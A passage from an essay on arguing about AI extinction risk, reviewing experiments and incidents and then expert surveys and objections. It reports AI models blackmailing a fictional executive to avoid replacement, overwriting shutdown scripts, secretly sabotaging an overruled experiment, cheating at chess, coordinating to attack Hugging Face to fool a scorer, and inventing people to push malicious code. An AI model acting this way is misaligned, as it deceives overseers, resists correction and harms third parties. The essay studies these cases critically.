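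In another version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether it was in a test. It blackmailed Kyle in 55.1 percent of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those where it wrote that it was in a test. Anthropic suggests that staged experiments may therefore understate the problem. That's possible, but the headline figure is also fragile. Blackmail happened in at most about 30 percent of all 500 runs, even if the model did it every time it gave no verdict, so adding one paragraph with this question cut the blackmail rate by roughly two-thirds.

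According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on this blackmail test. The company now thinks the behavior came mostly from the *pre-trained* model, the network that has only learned to predict text, and that later training failed to discourage it because nearly all the safety training was ordinary chat, without practice in using tools. More capable models then blackmailed less because their developers had worked on the problem.

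Training a model on good behavior in scenarios very like the test lowered its rate of misbehavior only from 22 to 15 percent, and training of that kind didn't improve its behavior on a broader assessment. Adding explicit ethical reasoning to the example answers used in training lowered the rate to 3 percent. Anthropic says its audits still can't rule out that Claude would choose to take catastrophic action in some situation.

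Researchers who look for new misbehavior also keep finding it. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested models in a fictional research project where the AI agent has objected to an experiment and its boss has overruled it. In 11 of 20 runs, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work, for instance by swapping in a file of zeros so that the experiment would run normally but do nothing. Ten of the other eleven models never sabotaged it secretly, though most of those ten sometimes interfered and told the team. The researchers warn against reading the results as a ranking because they tuned the scenario against a few models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test.

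For now, developers can train away a particular misbehavior they know about, but people find others when they search. This is decent evidence that stronger models will still misbehave in some way, but poor evidence that they will misbehave more.

### Shutdown during a maths test

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behavior, gave models a series of maths problems. Partway through, it told them that asking for the next problem would trigger a script to shut them down. Palisade counted a model as resisting shutdown if it still answered later problems. Some models overwrote the shutdown command, sometimes after being explicitly told not to.

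Palisade's researchers concluded that resistance to shutdown may arise in some leading systems in some situations, and may be hard to eliminate. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* accepts that some systems may already resist in some situations, but notes that most of the results for twelve of the models could just as well count as evidence against widespread resistance. So "AI resists shutdown" is a fair summary for only a few of the models and misleading for the rest.

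Another possible explanation is that some models, told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, gave the first instruction too much weight. That is still a worrying fault in a machine people need to be able to switch off. But it differs from wanting to avoid being shut down, and researchers can't tell the two apart by counting the problems a model answered.

### Washoe and the swan

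*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) makes that kind of objection to the whole field. The paper, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, compares research on AI "scheming" (covertly pursuing misaligned goals) to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. When a chimpanzee named Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", people were thrilled, but nobody had counted how often she would produce such a pair of signs by chance. When the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realizing it.

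Summerfield and colleagues see the same reliance on anecdotes in AI research. In one famous anecdote, GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit and got the worker to solve a test meant to keep out machines by falsely claiming to be blind. People who repeat the story rarely mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

They also object to missing controls. In a study of models that cheated at chess, the researchers' definition of a hack covered unexpected moves, which might only have been bad moves. (They accept that one model, OpenAI's o3, did cheat, since it tried to rewrite the board in 74 percent of its games.) Sometimes a model's behavior seems threatening only because of the scenario used in the test. Suppose a model is told to recommend one dessert, then told that another is better, and it wavers between them. This wouldn't seem dangerous,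 though formally it resembles a model wavering between its task and its own shutdown.

Summerfield and colleagues' last complaint is about words that imply intention, such as "pretending" or "willing". A language model can play many characters, like an actor, and an actor who plays a gangster convincingly hasn't revealed a wish to commit crimes. They argue that a study showing a model can blackmail someone demonstrates a capability but leaves open whether the model tends to do it. They also say we don't know that the tendency grows with the capability as models get bigger. This objection directly challenges the premise the short argument needs.

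Some of these criticisms don't apply well to Anthropic's study, which reported rates and included a control condition showing that the threat and the conflict produced the blackmail. The charge that the scenario was built to get a bad result does apply, and Anthropic admits this. Anecdotes also have a legitimate use, since one well-documented run is enough to refute the claim that "a well-trained model would never do that", though it can't show that models often do.

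### 700 agents attack Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, and meant to keep the agents isolated from each other. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had scripted the communication or the attack. Two of the three investigators work at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, and the third is Redwood Research's chief scientist.

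After reading the agents' messages and written reasoning, the investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. This partly corrected the first accounts of the motive, such as Fortune's (2026) report in late July that the models were looking for answers to the test and may not even have considered this cheating. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible by the permitted route. They recognized that the attack was out of bounds and unethical, and joined in because they expected it to help the group's research into cheating. To help the others, some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing.

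This looks like a failure of steering, and not much like self-preservation or the paperclip machine. The agents had instructions to use only one specified weakness, and hundreds of copies of a leading company's models ignored those instructions for days. The failure wasn't a complete surprise, since agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed, and failed to act on, several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. This may be the most useful part of the story for a speaker, because it is evidence that nobody will fix the problem in time, a premise people usually have to support with guesses about commercial pressure.

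The investigation has limits as evidence for the argument. There was so much text that the investigators relied on AI agents to analyze it, and those agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The investigators did not examine how training had produced the behavior, or whether the attacking agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. About 95 percent of the attacking agents were copies of an unreleased research model that the investigators describe as highly persistent, so the case is weaker evidence about the models people use every day.

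### A simulation that wasn't

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the real systems of three organizations during hacking tests. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, this happened in six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. The review covered runs in which a model could have reached the internet, so the rate among runs that actually had a connection may be much higher.

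This is a weak example of an AI escaping. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* explains that the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it. A model that attacks what it has been told is a practice target is following instructions. The failure happened because people were wrong about what the model could reach. That can be just as harmful to the company attacked, but it is little evidence of the model's goals. Anthropic later reported a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed, so a speaker who quotes the total should expect it to change.

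### A stranger with a pull request

AISI, whose researchers wrote the chimpanzee paper, had its own incident that same month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet. Nine of those runs used Anthropic's Mythos 5 and accounted for 17 of the actions, and a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two. Mythos 5 had 43 runs in all, so it took unauthorized actions in about a fifth of them.

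In the worst incident, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

No agent broke out of its test environment. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It had not told them to leave real people alone, because that hadn't seemed necessary for models with safety training. Unlike the agents at OpenAI, which broke a rule they had been given, these agents broke one that nobody had written down and that the developers' training had failed to teach them, though any decent human employee would have known it. Developers who have to list every forbidden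 act in advance can't control a system in situations they haven't foreseen.

AISI can't say when the agent understood that its actions were real. It also blames the difficulty of the task, which a faulty prompt sometimes made look impossible to complete without going out of bounds. But AISI notes that the agent also misbehaved in some runs where it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

Lynch and colleagues also mention a case outside testing, in which an agent ran on OpenClaw, a tool that gives an AI broad permissions. After a maintainer of the software library matplotlib rejected its code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind.

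### Real events, unknown motives

The objection that the misbehavior was staged does not apply to these events. OpenAI did not invent an affair for the model to exploit, and the maintainer was a real person. A sceptic can still object that the conditions were unusual, with hacking tasks, disabled filters and sometimes impossible goals. But this objection is weaker than it was against Anthropic's invented company, because companies do run their models under such conditions and will run stronger ones under them too.

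They don't establish the agents' motive. The agents may have been pursuing a high score because training rewards high scores, copying how hackers behave in the text they learned from, or treating the task as a game. A commenter on a post by one of the investigators, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, suggests simply that the system tries very hard to finish its task, and that hiding information or influencing the evaluator sometimes helps. The investigator considers this "a major warning shot", and both views could be right.

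Why a model misbehaved matters a lot for predicting what the next model will do. If the cause is that training rewards success and tolerates cheating, there is good reason to expect it to last, since companies can sell a model's persistence and would rather not train it out. If the cause is a badly written task, someone can rewrite the task. METR has called for investigations that would settle this, and The Decoder lists what they would have to establish, including whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehavior and whether the developer's fixes would address the root cause. Until someone carries out those investigations, the premise that the cause will persist is a reasonable guess.

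### Rewriting a headline

The claim that "AI blackmailed its engineer to survive" comes from the report that Anthropic released with its Claude 4 models. Willison quotes the original passage in his blog post *Agentic Misalignment*. The engineer and the extramarital affair used to blackmail him were both fictional. A later, larger study used an executive instead of an engineer.

"AI" is too broad, since the rates in that study ranged from 0 to 96 percent depending on the model. "To survive" is the bigger problem, because Anthropic says it is unclear how much of the behavior came from a desire for self-preservation. When the researchers kept the threat of replacement but removed the goal they had assigned, Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed Kyle in 86 percent of runs. But seven of the 16 models did so in 6 percent or fewer, including GPT-4.1, which went from 80 percent to none, so survival alone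 wasn't the reason for those models.

An accurate version would be: "In a 2025 experiment designed to tempt it, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 usually threatened to expose a fictional executive's affair unless he cancelled its replacement." This is much longer and less exciting, but a listener who looks it up will find that it is true. It still supports the point that the safety training of the time did not reliably stop a model from doing something it described as wrong. Leaving out the date would invite the reply that newer Claude models score zero.

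### How far this gets you

These cases bear on the second half of the running example, "nobody knows how to steer them". The attack on Hugging Face is the strongest evidence that nobody can steer AI models reliably, although the models stayed within bounds in most of AISI's 122 runs.

There is a large gap between these incidents and human extinction. The agents at OpenAI were trying to get a high score, and the one that deceived a maintainer was trying to solve an exercise. As far as anyone has found, none of them had a goal that went beyond its task or required power over people in general. One human reviewer stopped the worst of the AISI actions, and AISI shut down every run within an hour of the alert. In another Anthropic experiment, the one that comes closest to killing, the model could cancel an emergency alert and leave Kyle to die in a server room. Seven of ten models did so in more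 than half their runs. Anthropic calls the setup "extremely contrived", and it threatened only one fictional person.

A speaker who wants to argue from these cases that AI could cause human extinction has to add the rest of the long argument, in particular that stronger systems will have larger aims and will be able to achieve them. A speaker with a more modest conclusion can leave that out and say, "OpenAI's own agents broke the rules of a test and hacked another company to cheat on it. OpenAI missed the warning signs, and it is still trying to build stronger agents." This speaker has made no claim about what the agents wanted, so showing that they only wanted to pass the test would not refute the argument.

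## Citing worried experts

A speaker can also cite the people who know AI best instead of presenting evidence, as in "The scientists who invented this technology think it could kill us all." The listener has to believe that these people's worry is a good guide to the danger, but doesn't need an opinion about AI's goals or takeovers. Such trust is often sensible, as when someone takes an electrician's word that a wire is unsafe to touch.

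### Twenty-two words in 2023

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published its famous one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* in May 2023. The signatories declare that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ...". The Center wanted to make the subject easier to raise and to show worried people how many others shared their concern.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists, signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction from AI, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories also included professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology, and staff confirmed signatures by email or personal contact. No leaders from Meta had signed.

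The sentence contains no mechanism, probability, date or policy. People can sign it whether they fear an engineered virus, a machine with its own plans, or, like Bruce Schneier, neither as a cause of extinction. These omissions probably helped the Center collect such an impressive list of signatories.

The headline of the Center's press release went further than this wording. It put the risk of extinction from AI "on scale with nuclear war", which is a claim about the size of the risk, while the signatories had made a claim about priorities. Two dangers can have the same priority without being the same size, for example if one is more likely and the other more neglected.

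### Two later texts with demands

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, published a statement that does propose a policy. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 134,000 people have signed. The institute highlights Bengio, Hinton and eight Nobel laureates, but also the broadcaster Glenn Beck, the former White House strategist Steve Bannon and the singer Kate Bush. Kate Bush's signature isn't evidence about AI, but it is weak evidence of public support, which is one of the two conditions for lifting the ban.

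The AI executives whom the Institute names are Emad Mostaque and Peng Zhang, and not the three company heads who signed in 2023.

The July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" came from employees of AI companies. Willison counts 1,324 of them among the signatories, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". As The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, they don't ask for a stop or a pause. Fortune (2026) calls the language careful and slightly vague, and the letter doesn't say when the tools should be used.

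A speaker who cites one of these texts should attribute its demand only to the people who signed it. Hinton and Bengio support a ban on superintelligence, so a speaker can fairly cite them for one, but not "the heads of the leading AI companies" from the 2023 list, who haven't endorsed a ban.

### What makes an expert worth believing

People have good reasons to trust weather forecasters, but those reasons apply much less to AI researchers who warn about catastrophe. A forecaster has made thousands of predictions, and anyone can check how many came true. She looks at the data herself, the question falls within her subject, and a rival who would love to prove her wrong usually agrees with her about tomorrow's weather.

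Worried experts have no track record on this question, because nobody has built a superintelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes the same point about forecasts of human-level AI, and describes some evidence that forecasters put it 15 to 25 years away whenever they are asked. Experts' answers also depend heavily on how the question is framed. In late 2024, AI Impacts asked researchers when machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined answer was 2042. When it asked about automating every occupation, the answer was 2098. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, says that the survey team can't fully explain the gap.

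Superforecasters, people who have done unusually well in forecasting tournaments, tend to worry less than AI specialists do. In a 2023 study, their estimates of existential risk from AI were roughly a tenth of the specialists'. But the superforecasters' records come from questions that resolve within a few years, such as elections, so it's unclear whose judgment to prefer.

*Independence* matters because ten people who read the same essay provide less evidence than ten who worked the answer out separately. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) is an extreme example. It reports how 241 language models answered a standard survey question. Their median answer was 10 percent, and nine in ten answered between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. These answers should not be counted as 241 independent estimates, because the models learned from overlapping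 collections of text. Eighteen percent of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the models are probably echoing what people have written.

Human researchers copy each other much less than that. When 1,321 of them answered the same question in 2023, the middle 90 percent of answers ran from 0 to 70 percent. This wide spread suggests that they think for themselves, but it also means that most of their answers must be far from correct.

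### Experts on which premise?

Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech, thinks computer scientists are the wrong experts on existential risk from AI. Intelligibberish's *A Georgia Tech Researcher Says AI Apocalypse Fears Are Misplaced* summarizes his review of 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk, which found bold claims with little support. He says computer scientists are so impressed by how well AI works that they "are not very good at placing it into a social and historical context".

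Mueller's point applies to only some of the seven premises above. People who build AI are the natural experts on whether companies will succeed, whether the systems will have goals of their own, and how far training will miss its target. They have no special authority on whether intelligence brings power, whether people could defeat a hostile AI, or whether anyone will fix the problem in time, because those questions are about governments, armies and markets. So Mueller gives a good reason to doubt a computer scientist's overall probability of doom, but hardly any reason to doubt their claim that nobody can reliably choose what goals these systems will have.

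His argument also applies to him. He works on internet governance, but part of his case is technical, including the claim that present systems act only on people's prompts. That claim looks dated, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so after their developers had told them to stay within bounds. Nobody is an expert on all seven premises, which is one reason to prefer the long argument to anybody's authority.

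Agreement is more convincing when it comes from people who disagree about other things. Bannon and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, both signed the 2025 statement. But they disagree about politics, not machine learning, so their signatures are more useful for judging how a ban might get through Congress than whether AI is dangerous. A better test is whether people with the same technical background agree, and they don't. Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio signed the 2023 statement, while LeCun thinks the probability of an AI catastrophe is effectively zero.

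### Who profits from the warning

When the 2023 statement came out, the Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in a headline whether it was a marketing ploy. The suspicion is reasonable, because a company that says its product could end the world is also telling investors that the product is very powerful. It may want regulations that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

AI companies also have reasons to play down the danger, since customers and regulators don't like dangerous products. Meta's leaders, who didn't sign, also had AI to sell. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning, said that "this is not a marketing stunt". Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces his post, in which he says that many executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press and sound more frightened in private. His word doesn't settle the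 question, but he was giving up a job at a leading company, which makes promotion an unlikely motive.

A financial motive is a reason to discount what someone says, but not to believe the opposite. If a smoke alarm salesman tells you that your house is on fire, it's still worth checking. The easiest way to answer the charge is to cite people who don't sell AI, such as Bengio, a university professor. If you quote an AI company's employee, it helps to say who pays them. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind did this in an interview about the risks, telling viewers to be suspicious because an AI lab pays her.

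### Who gets asked

Phuong's interview is part of a series that Palisade Research, the nonprofit behind the shutdown tests, conducted with twelve current and former employees of leading labs. Several of them talk openly about extinction. But according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on the series, Palisade acknowledges that it found people through its contacts, that those who agreed mostly had something to say, and that members of safety teams are overrepresented. The interviews are good evidence that some insiders are very worried, but they don't show how many are.

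Similar filtering happens over whole careers. People who find the argument for catastrophe convincing are more likely to go into AI safety, while people who find it silly do something else and rarely write refutations. After ten years, nearly all specialists in the argument believe it, just as nearly all theologians believe in God. Filtering can also favor optimists about AI, since people who expect little from AI are less likely to work on it.

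Different groups' answers to nearly the same question show how large these effects are. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that attendees at an event on the subject at Harvard gave a median of about 50 percent before it began. AI researchers had given 5 percent in 2023. The wording differed a little and the surveys were more than two years apart, but the researchers who ran the Harvard survey think their self-selected audience is probably part of the explanation.

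### What the surveys asked

AI Impacts has tried hardest to avoid this problem. Katja Grace, who leads its surveys, explains in its *FAQ* that her team writes to every author it can reach from six leading AI conferences and journals, describes the subject vaguely as the future of AI progress, and pays people to respond. AI Impacts published its latest round in September 2026, though researchers had answered it in December 2024. Field's smaller survey, in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), asked about beliefs instead of probabilities.

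| Survey | Who answered | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 researchers, 15% of those invited (1,321 got this question) | Probability that AI advances cause extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI Impacts, late 2024, as Portfolio reports it | 2,052 researchers, 10% of those invited (1,580 after screening) | The same | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
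| Field | 111 researchers, engineers and graduate students, about 10% of those invited | Should technical AI researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | 78% agree |

The median doubled between the two AI Impacts rounds, but the mean rose by only about two points. People answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 when a few more of them pick the larger figure. It would be wrong to say that researchers became twice as worried.

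With a 10 percent response rate, the people who replied may have been mostly those who were already worried. Grace has a good answer for 2023. The median was also 5 percent among respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, and they are unlikely to have taken the survey out of concern about extinction. In the latest round, across all versions of the question, 51 percent of 1,489 people gave at least a 10 percent chance, which is about 760 of the nearly 20,000 invited. "Hundreds of AI researchers" is therefore accurate even if nobody else invited would agree, but "half of AI researchers" is accurate only if the people who replied are typical.

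Grace acknowledges other weaknesses. The question combines extinction with disempowerment, and she suspects that many respondents had something other than extinction in mind. People also struggle with small probabilities. In a different study, one group gave estimates of the chance of extinction nearly a million times lower after researchers showed them examples, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". Grace replies that she knows of only one such result, and that someone who means a tiny fraction of a percent would type 0 or 1, not 5.

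Field's 78 percent sounds more impressive than it is, because "should be concerned" is easy to agree with. In the same survey, 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks. The two figures add up to 121 percent, so at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both statements.

Only 21 percent of Field's respondents said they knew the idea of instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63 percent had at most heard of it. (The paper's abstract wrongly gives 21 percent as the share who had heard of it.) Field suggests that much skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments. That's possible, but the correlation is weak, at -0.23, and skepticism could also cause unfamiliarity, since people who think a subject is silly don't read about it. Most of the safety researchers in his sample also came from the fellowship program that funded the study. The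 familiarity figures do show that most of these experts haven't studied the long argument, so their worry or lack of it shouldn't be taken as a judgment of that argument.

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel is useful for a different premise, how fast AI will improve. According to Portfolio, the experts expected more progress than the public did in 71 percent of the forecasts, but the median expert expects much less than the heads of the leading labs do. A speaker who says "experts think superintelligence is close" should check that the claim doesn't rest only on the views of lab heads.

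The definition of "catastrophic" needs checking too. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, uses the word for anything that kills more than a million people or does more than $100 billion of damage. A bad hurricane can do that much damage without ending human control.

### Picking a number

Individual experts have given almost every possible probability:

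- Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, puts extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).
- The same article gives about 50 percent for Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with no date attached.
- It also cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI said 70 percent within three years, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.
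- Field cites 99 percent for Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, and less than 1 percent for LeCun.

You can't average these estimates, because they are about different events, periods and conditions. Anyone who quotes just one is in effect picking a number they like and then finding an expert who agrees. Paul Christiano avoided the problem in September 2026 by giving no number. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

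Expert estimates of the risk vary, so a claim of consensus is easy to rebut. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) claims "broad consensus" that misaligned AI poses a significant threat of catastrophe. Part of its evidence is a survey in which 38 percent of researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, but most gave a lower chance.

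The dissenters also have reasons, which a list of names doesn't answer. LeCun has long argued that intelligence doesn't make a machine want to dominate anyone, and that today's language models won't lead to human-level intelligence. Mueller adds that an AI in a data center would need people to build its robots and supply its power. Some of Field's respondents worried more about companies misusing AI, or about slow damage to society from fake news and inequality. If a speaker relies on Hinton's authority, the listener can fairly cite LeCun in reply, and they then have to discuss the arguments themselves.

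### What to say instead

One reason Grace gives for running her surveys is that people used to say nobody who works on AI worries about extinction. If that were true, the public could relax, but the surveys show it's false. She thinks the numbers are rough estimates, and that they are a reason to study the danger urgently and carefully more than to act on the exact figures.

A short case can cite worried experts like this: "Companies are building minds smarter than us, and nobody knows how to steer them. In a large survey, half the AI researchers who answered saw at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or something about as bad. They could be wrong, but we should find out before we build these minds."

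The claim would be false or unsupported without the words "who answered" and "something about as bad". The last sentence asks for an investigation, which the survey can justify. Its authors say it can't support a conclusion like "so there's a 10 percent chance we all die". It also doesn't support "so AI researchers want to slow down". When AI Impacts asked researchers what pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34 percent chose slower than now, 34 percent chose faster, and 29 percent chose the current speed.

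## Answering the common objections

Most people answer a short case with an equally short objection, such as "so unplug it", and few cite a rival expert. Like the short case, the objection usually leaves out premises.

The research group Rethink Priorities has collected evidence on which objections people raise. It showed 1,101 Americans the 2023 statement on extinction risk and asked them why they agreed or disagreed. It then sorted the explanations of the 342 who disagreed into themes. Some people mentioned more than one.

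| Theme | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| AI will stay under our control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of it, for example because it has no feelings | 5.0% |
| This is science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no body | 0.6% |

These people were a minority. In an earlier survey by the same group, 59 percent agreed with the statement and 26 percent disagreed. The reasons people give may not be their real ones, and a different statement might have drawn different objections. But the table helps a writer decide what to leave out. Only two of the 342 mentioned AI's lack of a body, so a three-sentence case can probably skip it.

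### "We can switch it off"

Turing considered this reply in another of his 1951 radio talks. He imagined people keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", and said we should feel greatly humbled even so, though he didn't claim the switch would fail. In Field's survey, 35 percent of the experts agreed that we can always just turn off AIs that behave badly, but the few safety researchers in his sample disagreed strongly.

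*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) gives a more careful version of this objection. In it, seven philosophers and policy researchers, one of them at the Future of Life Institute, reconstruct three arguments that critics usually make in interviews and opinion pieces, and they call this one the *checkpoints for intervention* argument. According to this argument, before a superintelligence could destroy us, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, let it gain access to terrible weapons, and fail to switch it off. Humans can step in at each point, so they can prevent the disaster.

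The five chances for humanity that make the argument appealing aren't independent. The competition that leads companies to build such a system would also push them to automate everything and leave it running.

Swoboda and colleagues reject the last four checkpoints because a superintelligence, by definition, greatly exceeds us at planning and persuasion. They conclude that it would probably make its own money, hack its way to weapons and copy itself before anyone tried to switch it off. This reply is too short because it takes the machine's abilities from a definition, without showing that a real system would have them all at once or that they would be enough to take control of a weapon with no network connection. It also leaves out systems that are dangerous but well short of superintelligence, which an off switch might stop.

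A better reply is that shutting down a system deeply involved in power grids or finance could cause widespread disruption. Suppose an AI handles payments for a large bank and somebody notices a few odd transfers. Turning it off would stop millions of people's wages that day, while the danger is only a suspicion, so the manager would probably ask for more evidence. This could happen even if the AI weren't exceptionally intelligent and didn't resist being shut down. Customers have already pressured OpenAI into bringing back a chatbot it had retired.

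The remaining checkpoint is the first, where Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer is "don't build one". Swoboda and colleagues find this more promising than the later checkpoints, but they doubt that people would recognize the dangerous system in advance or agree not to build it. No leading lab joined the six-month pause that an open letter requested in 2023. Still, anyone who relies on Pinker's answer is proposing a policy, so it's fair to ask whether they would support it.

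The off switch is a good answer to the claim that today's AI can't be stopped, since AISI shut down its misbehaving agents within an hour of the alert. But the off switch is a poor answer to the concern that we'll depend on AI too much to use it in time.

### "The real danger is people"

The *argument from human frailty*, the second reconstruction, starts from the premise that AI threatens us only when people are careless, greedy, ignorant or malicious. If so, we can reduce the danger by dealing with those failings, which we have good reason to do anyway, and there is little need to spend much on scenarios about superintelligence.

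Swoboda and colleagues accept much of this, but not the last step. People working on human failings can also study how AI could escape control, and they may need to in order to know which failings matter. Swoboda and colleagues also raise a dilemma about the starting point. Some disasters might come from many researchers who each behave sensibly but whose results combine badly. If the critic calls that a human failing too, then every technological disaster comes from human failings, and the claim no longer helps you decide what to do.

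Plane crashes help answer the objection that the problem is people, not AI. Nearly all crashes were caused partly by someone's mistake, if you count designers and mechanics, but investigators still have to understand metal fatigue. A speaker can also accept most of the objection without weakening the argument, because "Companies are racing to build AI they can't control" is already a complaint about people.

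### "Why would it want to harm us?"

People who ask this often assume that a machine would need hatred, or at least feelings, to harm us. The usual reply is that an indifferent machine with other goals could harm us as a side effect. That answers the assumption, but two stronger versions of the objection need a fuller reply.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Swoboda and colleagues quote, doesn't believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about values such as not killing everyone. The short answer is that a machine can know what we value without caring about it. This shows that indifference is possible, but not that it's likely.

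The other version comes from Blake Richards and three fellow AI researchers, who argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would want to keep us alive because it would need people to supply its energy and chips, much as we need plants to supply our oxygen. This is a good objection to the idea that an AI would kill everyone soon after it became clever enough. Richards and his co-authors accept that a fully automated economy would change this dependence on people, but they think that's a long way off.

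The comparison with plants is less comforting than it is meant to be, though. We need plants, and we decide where they grow, which ones to breed and when to cut them down. If AI needed and controlled us in the same way, we would survive but have no say in our future, which is disempowerment. A speaker who claims only that AI could disempower us can accept the whole objection.

### "It only predicts text"

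*Y'all are over-complicating these AI-risk arguments*, by dynomight, asks readers to imagine aliens with an IQ of 300. One reader objected that current AI is just "a fancy guessing algorithm", and another replied that nobody seriously claims that current language models are the AI people worry about. That reply would have been reasonable a few years ago, but it now concedes too much, because many short versions of the argument are about language models.

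A good answer to the objection that AI "only predicts text" is to explain how predicted text leads to actions. A program runs parts of the model's output as commands and adds the results to what the model reads before it produces more text. If the model accurately predicts what a skilled hacker would type next, and the program runs it, the result is a real hack. Developers also train these models further by rewarding them for completing tasks, so "only predicts text" describes just the first stage of training.

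The word "only" in the objection "it only predicts text" wrongly implies that the system can't be very capable. Chess programs only calculate moves, and they beat every human player. There is still room to doubt that AI will have goals, because a system can carry out a long task without having plans of its own. In Field's survey, 37 percent agreed that future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives. These people also tended to agree that we can always turn AIs off and that people overstate catastrophic risks. Someone who gives up the first objection will therefore often move to "we can switch it off", so it may save time to ask early on whether they expect AI to remain a tool, and why.

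### "This is science fiction"

Writers about AI risk worry a lot that people will dismiss the subject as silly, but only about ten people in the Rethink Priorities survey raised that objection. Some people who find it silly may have given a more respectable reason, but the result is some evidence that the worry is out of date.

Calling an AI catastrophe science fiction doesn't show whether it could happen. People usually reply that submarines and moon landings were once science fiction too, but so were time machines, which still don't exist. A researcher interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* makes a better objection. Books about superintelligence contain wonderful stories, which makes the danger easy to talk about, but "just because it's simple and easy" to discuss doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there.

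Some critics object that vivid stories can make people worry too much about AI. This is a fair warning, especially about comparisons such as aliens and paperclips, but it doesn't show that people do worry too much. The best response is to use fewer stories. Someone who starts with the Hugging Face attack still has to defend an interpretation of it, but critics can't dismiss the events as fiction.

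The word "minds" in the running example makes this worse. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of describing AI in human terms, suggests that such language may make speculative agents and minds seem vivid. It also notes that researchers haven't yet established how much this matters.

### "People have always predicted doom"

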